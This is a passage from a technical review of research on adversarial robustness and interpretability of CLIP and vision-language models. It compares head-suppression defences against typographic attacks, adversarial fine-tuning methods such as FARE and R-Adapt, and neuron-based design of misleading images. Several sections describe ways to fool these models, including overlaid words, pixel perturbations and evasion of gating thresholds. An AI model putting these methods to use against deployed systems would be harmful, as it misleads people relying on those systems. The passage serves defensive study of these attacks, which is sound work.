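The Clarity Score has a different weakness. It uses CLIP's own embeddings to judge whether pictures are alike, and CLIP places pictures with the same written word close together. If a latent responds to the word "sale" and its top pictures all contain that word, the score may be high, as it would be for a latent that responds to an object.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 2,500 pictures with different overlays. For each one, they calculated the Clarity Score once with embeddings from CLIP and once with embeddings from DINOv2, an image network trained without captions. The table shows how each version of the score correlates with the measured effects.

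| Overlay | ViT-B/16, CLIP | ViT-B/16, DINOv2 | ViT-H/14, CLIP | ViT-H/14, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| One word | 0.479 | 0.590 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Five words | 0.166 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.284 |
| 100 words | 0.329 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.401 | 0.313 |
| Overlay without text | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.251 | 0.177 |

When each picture carried one of five words, the CLIP-based score became useless for ViT-H/14, while the DINOv2-based score still worked. Putting the same word on every picture did less harm, probably because it makes all pictures more alike and so raises every latent's score. With several words, scores rise only for latents that respond to a particular word, because the pictures that activate them share that word.

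The model's owner chooses the scoring pictures, so this isn't a practical attack. But it could matter to a company that scores a model on its own product photographs, many of which carry the same brand names. DINOv2 embeddings would be safer in that case, although they predicted the effects less well on pictures without an overlay.

The main text also presents the agreement between Clarity and nTAS as support for both. The two scores ranked heads similarly in all 29 late layers of the five models, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But both scores depend on the same dictionaries, so the measured effects of removing heads are a stronger check than this agreement.

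### Random heads

If suppressing almost any late heads helped, the choice of heads would hardly matter. Liu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each the same size as the set that the Clarity Score selected. The changes in accuracy on attacked pictures, in points, were:

| Model | Average of 20 draws | Best draw | Clarity selection |
|---|---|---|---|
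| ViT-B/16 | −5.1 | +11.8 | +18.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | −0.8 | +11.7 | +14.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | +7.9 | +16.5 | +23.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +4.8 | +16.4 | +18.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | −3.7 | +12.6 | +12.8 |

The selected heads beat the best random draw on every model, though only by 0.2 points on ViT-bigG/14. Random draws also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points on average, and by 62 points in the worst case.

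The random draws and the Clarity selection may have been tested on different images. The paper reports the random results on ImageNet-100-Text and the selection's results on ImageNet-100-Text-D, where an image editing model added lettering such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks. On a separate portion of ImageNet-100-Text, the Clarity selection gained 14.9 points on ViT-H/14, less than the best random draw. The selection is still far better than an average draw, but its advantage on that model is probably smaller than the table suggests.

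Having a larger effect than random heads also doesn't show that the selected heads deal only with text. In GPT-2, Huang chose five heads that mattered for copying words. On new examples, they had a far larger effect than random heads, including random heads from the same layers. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274). For CLIP, measuring the loss of accuracy on pictures without text provides a similar check.

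### How Defense-Prefix works

Azuma and Matsui protect CLIP without changing any head. Their method, Defense-Prefix, is the learned artificial word that goes before each class name in the prompt. They trained its embedding on pairs of pictures, each with an original and a copy that has a wrong class name printed on it, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence term is the usual classification error on the attacked copy. The identity term penalises changes that the prefix makes to the class probabilities on the original picture. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.55% to 60.91% with the identity term, compared with 55.43% without it.

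The image embeddings stay the same, so a company that has stored millions of them can keep using them. The prefix also transferred to RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP, without further training. When Azuma and Matsui supplied the correct boxes around the objects, the prefix raised the detection score on pictures with misleading words from 25.0 to 41.0.

Defense-Prefix recovers much of the accuracy lost to attacks without identifying any components, so accuracy under attack is only indirect evidence about heads.

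### Comparing the defences

Liu and colleagues compared their selections with Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on five OpenCLIP models. They reran both older methods with the published code and also quoted Hufe and colleagues' own results. The averages over the five models, in per cent, were:

| Defence | No added text | RTA-100 | Materzyńska | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
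| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, as reported | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | not reported |
| Clarity selection | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| nTAS selection | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

On RTA-100, nTAS is 4.7 points ahead of the rerun of Dyslexify but only 2.3 ahead of Dyslexify's reported results, and on PAINT the reported results are the best of all. Hufe and colleagues used more data to choose their heads, which may explain part of the difference.

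The rows also don't all rest on the same pictures. For Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, the percentages for the undefended models and the new selections correspond to 160 pictures, but those for Defense-Prefix and the rerun of Dyslexify correspond to 180. The additional 20 are probably the objects without an attack word, which would favour the older methods. RTA-100, with 1,000 pictures, is the most reliable column, and its results differ by model size:

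| Model | None | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify, rerun | Dyslexify, as reported | Clarity | nTAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.4 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6 | 62.9 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 62.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 60.9 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 |

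Ranking heads by attention worked about as well as the new scores on the two smaller models and better on ViT-L/14, but the new scores did better on the three larger models. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to noise in attention rankings, which they expect to grow with depth. However, the methods also search different layers and stop at different points. Dyslexify adds heads one by one from anywhere in the network, while the new methods apply a threshold within each of the last layers. A fair test of attention against attribution would use the same layers and select the same number of heads.

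No defence is best on every test. When Hufe and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix on ViT-L themselves, it reached 82.8% on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, compared with 60.6% for Dyslexify, but it scored lower than Dyslexify on RTA-100 and PAINT. Its accuracy on aircraft types fell by 3.4 points, twice as much as Dyslexify's. Liu and colleagues' comparison leaves out blurring the text, which beat Dyslexify on typed words in all five of Hufe and colleagues' models. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points, but it requires running a text detector on every picture.

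The headline gain of 46.9 points comes from one combination, the Clarity selection for ViT-H/14 tested on Materzyńska and colleagues' 160 pictures. The same selection gained 21.8 points on RTA-100.

### Losses on clean pictures and adaptive gating

According to the abstract, general image perception drops by at most 1%. That holds for the average over the five models but not for the largest, ViT-bigG/14. With the Clarity selection, that model lost 3.3 points on pictures without added text (95% interval 2.6 to 4.0), or 2.9 points when Liu and colleagues used only half of the pictures. With the nTAS selection, no model lost as much as 1 point. These figures come from a test with 100 classes, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability the models lose.

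To reduce the loss, they developed a version that suppresses a selected head only when it is unusually active. If φᵢ is the length of the vector that head i adds to the class token, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of this length on pictures without added text, the rule is to suppress the head if

$$\frac{\varphi_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

Suppose the average length is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and θ is 1. A picture with a sticky note raises the length to 6, two standard deviations above average, so the model suppresses the head. If another picture gives a length of 4.5, half a standard deviation above average, the model leaves the head unchanged. The gate responds to how active the head is, whether or not text caused the activity.

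Gating reduced the average clean loss of the Clarity selection from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it also lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 67.7% on RTA-100 and from 82.4% to 76.8% on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. For nTAS, gating reduced the clean loss from 0.4 to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy on RTA-100 by 1.4 points. On ViT-bigG/14, gating the Clarity selection reduced the clean loss to 0.4 points and raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-Text-D from 75.2% to 76.9%. Some heads in that selection therefore seem to help recognise objects, even in pictures that contain text.

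The title calls the method label-free, which is accurate for the Clarity selection without a gate because its threshold is fixed in advance. For nTAS, Liu and colleagues chose the selection threshold on a small set of attacked pictures. For the gate, they tried seven values of θ on each model and kept the one with the best accuracy on half of ImageNet-100-Text-D. This step requires attacked pictures with known labels. The gains on the other half were within about 1.5 points of those on the whole set, so overfitting to these pictures seems slight. Whether the same thresholds suit other kinds of text is less certain.

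### Chatbots

Liu and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the image encoders of seven chatbots, from the same three families as their earlier paper, and again zeroed the output of the selected heads. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by about 1 to 2.5 points for Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed for InternVL3.5.

For Gemma-3 12B, Liu and colleagues compared the selected heads with one random set of the same size. On the easy questions, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.7% with the selected heads and to 51.8% with the random ones. The selected heads did better only on the hard questions, by 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that selecting heads by score works better than chance in chatbots. For InternVL3.5, retraining the dictionary changed most of the selected heads in the deepest layer, so the scores may not have identified a stable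 set there.

### Untested attacks

None of these experiments involves an attacker who knows about the defence. Scrambled letters and real words produce similar rankings, so Liu and colleagues expect the defence to hold against new words and fonts. They list extreme warping, very low contrast and text aimed at heads outside the selection as plausible ways around it. Gating may add another weakness, because an attacker could look for lettering that changes the answer while keeping every selected head just below its threshold.

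## What do the model's internals show about adversarial perturbations?

Researchers found the attention heads that carry written words into CLIP's prediction by looking for heads that draw on the patches with text. The same search doesn't work for an adversarial perturbation, because it alters nearly every patch a little. Researchers have instead compared a network's activations for a clean image and its perturbed copy, and compared ordinary networks with ones trained to resist perturbations. The activations for the clean and perturbed images differ most in the last layers, but the trained networks' resistance seems to come mostly from the first layers.

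### From the first layer to the last

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed perturbations through a ViT-B with 12 layers. This network is an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, not a CLIP model. They took five pictures from each of 100 classes and paired each one with a random target picture from another class. The attack then changed the first picture slightly until its final class token resembled the target's. For each layer l, they measured how similar the class token was with and without the perturbation:

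$$s_l = \cos\big(\mathbf{z}_l^{\text{clean}},\ \mathbf{z}_l^{\text{perturbed}}\big)$$

Over the 500 pairs, the average similarity stayed high in layers 0 to 2, fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the class token also moved towards the target's. The patch tokens followed a similar pattern, and in layers 0 to 2, 80 to 100% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their clean counterparts. The outputs of the MLP blocks diverged earlier than those of the attention layers.

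Islam and colleagues also scored individual neurons by activation times gradient, summed over the patches, and listed the top 2% for the clean and perturbed versions of a picture. In the late layers, up to 60 to 70% of the neurons on the perturbed picture's list were missing from the clean picture's list. This share was low in the first three layers and dropped at the very end of the network.

Part of this pattern follows from the attack, which searches for a perturbation that makes the final class token match the target's, so a successful attack must produce a large difference at the end of the network. The neuron counts also aren't compared with those for an unaltered picture of the target class, which would activate different late neurons too. The counts therefore don't separate the perturbation's damage from the ordinary effects of a different answer.

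A small early difference can still be decisive because all later differences grow from it. If each of 12 layers enlarged a difference by half, it would end up about 130 times as large. Islam and colleagues concluded that a defence should act before the difference grows, and built one that scales down the affected neurons, for instance to a tenth of their activation. They report 77.8% accuracy on perturbed pictures without retraining the network.

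### TeCoA and FARE

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a pretrained network on perturbed images. At each step, an attack searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and training then updates the network to reduce that loss.

Mao and colleagues introduced the first version for CLIP in 2023, called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It uses labelled ImageNet pictures. If Iₙ is picture n and yₙ its class, TeCoA minimises

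$$\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p(y_n \mid I_n+\delta)$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, object that this trains the image encoder against the names of ImageNet's classes only, so it may distort the similarities with all other names. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor class names. With φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for the original one, it minimises

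$$\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(I_n+\delta)-\phi_0(I_n)\big\|_2^2$$

After fine-tuning, the embedding of a perturbed picture stays close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean one. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned both robust encoders with a perturbation bound of 4/255 and tested them with two attacks from the standard AutoAttack collection. The table gives ViT-L/14's average zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, on 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

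| Encoder | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Both methods make the encoder much harder to fool, and both cost a lot of clean accuracy.

### Swapping modules

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, used these models to find out which layers provide the resistance. They first compared the layers of the original and the fine-tuned models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two layers, let K and L be the tables of dot products between the representations of every pair of pictures, and let H be the matrix that subtracts averages. Then

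$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\ \mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

The similarity score is 1 if both layers arrange the pictures in the same way, up to rotation and scale. The first layer of the fine-tuned models resembled no layer of the original CLIP. The original's first layer was most similar to layers 3 to 6 of the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning seems to have moved the usual early processing a few layers later.

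In the main experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced the original CLIP's modules with FARE's one at a time, starting from the input. After each replacement, they measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. The original model scored 0%. Replacing only the embedding layer, the linear map that turns squares of the image into patch tokens, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also replacing the first layer's attention module raised it to 80.7%. This left little room for improvement from the other layers, since the original CLIP's clean accuracy on this dataset is 88.1%. The trend was the same with TeCoA's modules and on four other datasets.

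On some datasets unlike ImageNet (pictures of flowers, food and cars), replacing more of the deep layers with those from the fine-tuned model lowered accuracy both with and without an attack. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the fine-tuning used only ImageNet.

Replacing modules in order from input to output favours the early ones. If an early and a late module of FARE each provided the same protection, the early one would get all the credit because it was inserted first. Starting from the output, or replacing each module on its own, would reveal this overlap, just as switching off heads in groups reveals redundant heads.

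### Low-pass filtering and a nearly constant output

To see what had changed in the embedding layer, Nie and colleagues split its weights into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies describe slow changes in brightness, such as the outline of a large shape, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. They then subtracted the strengths in the original CLIP from those in FARE:

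$$\Delta S_{u,v} = \big|\mathcal{F}(W_{\text{FARE}})_{u,v}\big| - \big|\mathcal{F}(W_{\text{CLIP}})_{u,v}\big|$$

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequency. The difference was positive for low frequencies and around zero or negative for high ones. FARE's embedding layer therefore acts more like a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and weakens fast ones.

Averaging neighbouring pixels can remove a perturbation when the changes cancel out. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have a value of 120. If a perturbation changes them to 121 and 119, their average is still 120, so the perturbation disappears. But if it changes both to 121, their average is 121, and averaging removes nothing.

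In the first attention module of the original CLIP, the class token attends to the outlines and textures of objects, but in FARE it attends to white areas, often in the background. Nie and colleagues compared the module's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random pictures. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for FARE and 0.37 for the original CLIP. For pairs of unrelated photographs, the similarity was 0.98 for TeCoA, 0.985 for FARE and 0.37 for the original. They call this attention "input-insensitive" because the module's output hardly depends on the picture.

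However, a high cosine similarity can hide important differences. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second entries are opposites. If every output contains the same large constant, the similarity will be high even if the rest carries useful information. Subtracting the average output before comparing would show how much information about the image reaches the output.

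Nie and colleagues suggest that white areas are safe to attend to because their pixel values are already near the maximum of 255 and absorb small changes. This can only be part of the explanation, because an attack can still darken a white pixel by the full ε.

They also calculated Shapley values for the attention heads in FARE's first layer, this time measuring how much each head, rather than each image region, contributed to robustness on perturbed Caltech256 images. Most heads had positive values. The heads with the highest values concentrated on white areas, while the few with negative values had more diffuse attention maps that followed the objects, as in the original CLIP.

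Nie and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that ignoring texture in favour of stable areas makes the model robust. The values can show which heads FARE's robustness depends on, but the link to white areas comes from the attention maps of selected heads, and attention maps don't show what a head copies. Nie and colleagues also don't specify what replaces a head when it is removed, although this choice affects the values.

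### R-Adapt

If the first layers provide the robustness, it should be possible to add it to the original CLIP without retraining the other layers. Nie and colleagues built R-Adapt to do this. It keeps all of CLIP's weights and makes two changes at the input end of the model.

The first change is a blur, which multiplies each frequency of the picture by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

where D is the distance from the lowest frequency and D₀ is usually 40. A pattern that repeats 40 times across the picture keeps 61% of its strength, and one that repeats 80 times keeps 14%.

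The second change mixes a fixed "anchor" **A** into the output **h** of the first attention module:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \alpha\mathbf{A} + \beta\mathbf{h}$$

The anchor is the same for every picture. It can be the original CLIP's output for a white image, which requires no training, or a fine-tuned model's output for that image. In a version called R-Adapt+, Nie and colleagues start from the white image's output and adjust the anchor on 2,000 perturbed ImageNet pictures. The averages over 16 datasets, in per cent, were:

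| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from the original CLIP | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 |

For the anchor from FARE, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so the output of the first attention module is the same for every picture. Clean accuracy fell by only about 5 points, and the blur may account for some of that. The original CLIP can therefore recognise most things without any information from this module.

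Testing the two changes separately shows that they work best together:

| Change | Caltech256, clean | Caltech256, attacked | Food101, clean | Food101, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 0.0 |
| Anchor only | 88.3 | 44.2 | 84.1 | 16.3 | 42.2 | 1.8 |
| Blur only | 87.3 | 57.5 | 85.8 | 30.3 | 52.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 86.9 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 71.3 | 46.2 | 36.7 |

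On Food101, the two changes together raised accuracy under attack by 71.3 points, far more than the 46.6-point sum of their separate gains. The table also shows drops in clean accuracy of about 10 points on Food101 and almost 9 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The average over 16 datasets obscures these drops.

The method also helped chatbots recognize objects in attacked images. When Nie and colleagues attacked LLaVA with perturbations of up to 16/255, it named the original object in only 21.3% of its captions. An anchor learned from perturbations of the same size raised this to 85.3%. With Qwen3-VL, whose image encoder has a different design, the share rose from 28.7% to between 73.3% and 76.7%, depending on the size of the perturbations used to learn the anchor.

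### Did the attacker know about the defence?

A defence can appear strong because the attack targeted a different network. A proper attack on R-Adapt requires derivatives of the whole system, including the blur and the anchor. Both are easy to differentiate, so an informed attacker could concentrate the perturbation in the low frequencies that the blur lets through.

Nie and colleagues don't state whether they computed the attacks this way, and the project page for *What Makes VLMs Robust?* doesn't mention it either. The code could show whether they did, but in March 2026 it was still listed as "coming soon" in the repository, *R-Adapt* by Summu77.

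For several of the results, the researchers seem to have attacked the original CLIP and then shown the same pictures to every model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested how well such attacks transfer. Pictures they perturbed to fool LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder lowered its caption score from 115.5 to 3.1. With the fine-tuned FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 105.3 on the same pictures and 102.4 on clean ones. Transferred perturbations therefore hardly affect a fine-tuned encoder, although direct attacks do affect it.

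In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the fine-tuned models lost little accuracy under attack. TeCoA averaged 49.6% on clean images and, under one common attack, 48.7% at a bound of 1/255 and 48.4% at 4/255. In *Robust CLIP*, TeCoA lost more than 22 points at 4/255. The datasets and some details of the attacks differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain why quadrupling the bound lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in Nie and colleagues' tests.

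The results for FAB, another attack in AutoAttack, are also suspicious. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, so a larger bound normally allows more successes against a robust model. Yet accuracy stayed at 54.8% for FARE and 62.4% for R-Adapt+ when the bound rose from 2/255 to 4/255. Reusing the same perturbed images would give exactly this result. None of this is proof, but it is a good reason not to treat 57.2% as R-Adapt+'s accuracy against an informed attacker.

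The same doubt applies to the swapping experiment. If the perturbations targeted the original CLIP, a mixed network might resist them simply because its first layer processes the pixels differently. Blurring the image alone gave 57.5% on Caltech256, close to the 55.0% from FARE's embedding layer. Computing a new attack for each mixed network would show whether the early modules provide the robustness or whether changing them only disrupts an attack designed for a different network.

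### Robustness and failure can have different causes

Even if FARE's first layers make it robust, the original CLIP need not go wrong in its first layers. Suppose the original's first layers pass on a perturbation unchanged and its middle layers amplify it a hundredfold. Filtering out the perturbation in the first layers would prevent the error, but so would reducing the amplification in the middle layers. A fix that works in one place therefore doesn't show that the only fault, or even the main one, was there.

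R-Adapt comes closer to testing the original CLIP because it leaves the later layers unchanged. Perturbations made for the original can be reused here, since explaining a particular error means keeping the image fixed while changing the network. The anchor can then be treated as an ablation of the first attention module, and the recovery to 44.2% on Caltech256 shows that many of the errors depended on that module's normal output.

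However, an attack tunes its perturbation closely to one network, so many other changes to that network might also disrupt it. Nie and colleagues don't report a comparison in which they replace a later attention module's output with a constant. If that restored accuracy equally well, the effect would not be specific to the first layer. The version with an anchor from the original CLIP also differs from what they observed in fine-tuned models. It uses α = 1.2 and β = −0.8, which reverses the sign of the module's normal output, whereas the output in FARE is nearly constant. The sign change could partly reverse a perturbation's effect, which would help against attacks on the original CLIP without reproducing FARE's mechanism.

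A more direct test would be activation patching, which here means running the original CLIP on the perturbed image and replacing some of its activations with those from the clean image. Replacing the activations of all tokens after any layer would always restore the clean answer, because every later layer would receive clean input. The test is therefore informative only for smaller parts, such as one attention head, one MLP block or the tokens of one image region. It could show whether a few early components cause most of the error or many components each contribute a little.

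The similarity curves from Islam and colleagues don't settle this either, because they show where the difference is large but not which components produced it. But their results are consistent with those of Nie and colleagues. A perturbation may cause a small difference in the first layers that changes the predicted class only near the end of the network, so an early filter can work even though the visible change appears late.

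### Corruptions such as blur and noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found a similar delay between processing and visible effect. Despite the title, they studied blur and random noise, not perturbations computed to fool the network. Their model was again an ordinary classifier, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each type and strength of corruption, using 10,000 pictures.

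Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on pictures with noise. Fine-tuning on noise likewise barely changed accuracy on blurred pictures. This is a reason not to treat robustness as a single property, since a network can learn to cope with missing fine detail without learning to ignore false fine detail.

To see when the network reaches its answer, Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the class token after each layer, a version of the logit lens. On corrupted pictures, the fine-tuned models reached the correct class at an earlier layer than the original did, and the difference was clearer for blur than for noise. In the first layers, all the models gave the correct class about the same probability, and the most heavily fine-tuned ones gave it a higher probability than the others only in the middle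 to late layers. The improvement may have started earlier than this method can detect, because the final classifier can't decode most of what an early layer contains.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of each model and compared the latents for a clean picture with those for its corrupted copy. The distribution of similarities was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning did not fundamentally change what the network represents. But each similarity is between two pictures within one model, so two models could use quite different latents and still produce the same distribution. Comparing the latents of both models on the same picture would test the conclusion better.

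A simpler problem is that their account of attention leaves the direction of the effect unclear. They used entropy to measure how widely attention spreads over the patches, and compared clean and corrupted images. In one passage, they take a negative difference to mean that attention on the corrupted image is more concentrated, but in the next, they take a high difference to mean the same.

### Masking one head at a time

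*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* examines attention heads using several kinds of misleading pictures without pixel perturbations. The audit covers 22 models, including three versions of OpenAI's CLIP, four of FARE and two of TeCoA. Besides pictures with misleading text, it uses two other sources of what it calls natural adversarial images.

One source of images is ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes. It includes only photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong while giving the right class less than 15% confidence. People recognise about 90% of them. The other source is a set of generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. A genetic algorithm started with 20 prompts per animal and varied them over eight generations, keeping those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. The resulting scenes include two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day.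 CLIP's average accuracy on the final 1,000 pictures was 38.25%.

The adversarially fine-tuned models did worse than the original CLIP on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.17%, and on the sticky-note images of RTA-100, where they scored 31.6%. This is further evidence that perturbations and written words exploit different parts of the model's processing. A filter that removes fine noise leaves large letters intact, and fine-tuning on perturbed images doesn't train the network to ignore them.

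The audit then masked CLIP's attention heads one at a time, recorded how accuracy changed on each type of picture, and marked a head as critical if the change exceeded 15%. On pictures with misleading text, certain heads responded strongly to the writing. There was no consistent pattern on ImageNet-A or the generated animals, which the audit interprets as a more diffuse failure that pruning heads is unlikely to fix. In SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2, a model that combines an image encoder with a language model, no particular heads stood out on any of the pictures.

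The result for text agrees with the typographic circuits in the late layers but adds little detail. The audit doesn't identify the critical heads or specify whether its 15% threshold refers to a rise or a fall in accuracy. The direction matters because Hufe and colleagues gained only about 12 to 17 points on RTA-100 by switching off whole circuits of 8 to 29 heads, so a gain of more than 15 points from switching off a single head would be remarkable. A loss of that size might only mean that the network needs the head to recognise objects.

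The lack of a pattern on the other pictures is also hard to interpret. Errors on the text images share one kind of cause, while those on ImageNet-A have many, including clutter, unusual viewpoints and misleading backgrounds. Suppose masking one head corrects a fifth of the errors caused by backgrounds, and such errors make up a tenth of the total. Masking that head would then correct only 2% of all errors, far below the threshold. Sorting the pictures by cause first would make the test more likely to find a pattern.

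The same audit used a sparse autoencoder to look for unusual latents. On ImageNet, the most active latents responded to pictures from many classes, so their label entropy was high. On the misleading pictures, more latents were rarely active and had low label entropy. The audit concludes that such pictures shift activation from the model's main features to a scattering of specialised ones.

However, the datasets also have different numbers of classes, which changes the maximum possible entropy. A latent that responds equally to all classes has an entropy of about 10 bits (log₂ 1000) on ImageNet, but only about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) on the ten animal classes. Some decrease would therefore appear even if the network processed both sets in the same way. Clean pictures from the same ten classes would be a fairer comparison.

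### Predicting failures from neurons

The genetic algorithm found misleading prompts by trial and error, and its results don't show why those prompts work. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) instead describes what individual neurons in CLIP's MLP blocks contribute to the embedding, and uses those descriptions to design images that should fool the model.

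The usual scores say little about these neurons. A neuron's own term in the final sum is negligible, and switching it off often changes little because other neurons make up for it. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore traced the route from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output, which they call its second-order effect. If pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i and **w** is the vector that it adds to the residual stream, the effect on the embedding is

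$$\boldsymbol{\phi} = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i\, a_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf{w}\big)$$

where l is the neuron's layer, a is the weight with which head h of a later layer l′ copies token i into the class token, W is the matrix that this head applies to what it copies, and P maps the result into the space shared with text. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps, which the appendix treats separately. Only the first bracket depends on the picture. It determines how strongly the neuron contributes through each head, and the second bracket determines the direction.

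In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing a whole layer's second-order effects with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy most in layers 8 to 10, which are just before or among the attention layers that contribute most to the output. For layer 9, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When Gandelsman and colleagues instead replaced the neurons' activations inside the running network, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, which they attribute to self-repair by later layers. The first figure reflects what the neurons contributed in the intact network and the second reflects how well the network can do without them, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the second-order score is more accurate.

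Each neuron has a noticeable second-order effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. Its effects also lie mostly along a single direction **r**, so they can be written approximately as

$$\boldsymbol{\phi}(I) \approx x(I)\,\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b}$$

where the number x depends on the picture I and **b** is a constant vector. Keeping only this one direction for every neuron in a layer hardly reduced accuracy. In layer 9, it accounts for 48.2% of the variance on average, compared with 11.0% for the effects of ordinary ablation.

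Because **r** lies in the space shared with text, a few text embeddings can approximate it:

$$\mathbf{r} \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\,\mathbf{t}_j$$

Here **t**ⱼ is the embedding of a word or description, and nearly all the coefficients γⱼ are zero. The resulting lists show that many neurons serve several unrelated purposes. One neuron in layer 9 has a coherent list that includes "snowy" and "frost", but the list for another includes a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the folds on a bullmastiff's neck.

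An attacker could use such overlaps to fool the classifier. If a neuron responds to pinstripes and also pushes the embedding towards "limousine", a picture with a pinstriped suit may receive a higher score for "limousine" than it should. Gandelsman and colleagues search the lists for words that push towards a chosen wrong class, then use an image generator to make pictures that combine these concepts with an object of the right class. They report that the pictures fool CLIP at a significant rate. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the misleading content is visible, and producing it doesn't require derivatives with respect to the pixels.

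Predicting a new failure is a stronger test of an explanation than accounting for a past error. If a heatmap highlights the grass behind a misclassified bench, the error can be blamed on the grass, and if it highlights the bench, on the bench's unusual shape. Both explanations are made to fit a known error, whereas a prediction that pinstripes will produce the answer "limousine" could be wrong, because the new picture may keep its correct label or receive a different wrong one. With ten classes, an error unrelated to the prediction would match the predicted class only about one time in nine, if all wrong classes were equally likely.

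The new pictures could fool the classifier for other reasons. Adding any unusual object may confuse it, so the pictures need to be compared with ones that contain equally unusual but unrelated objects. Some of the listed words may also be close to the wrong class in CLIP's text space, in which case someone could have chosen them without knowing anything about the neurons. The best evidence for the neurons' role would come from a further ablation that replaces the second-order effects of the selected neurons with their averages. If this restores the right answer on the new pictures, and doing the same to other equally active neurons doesn't, then the error depends on the selected neurons.
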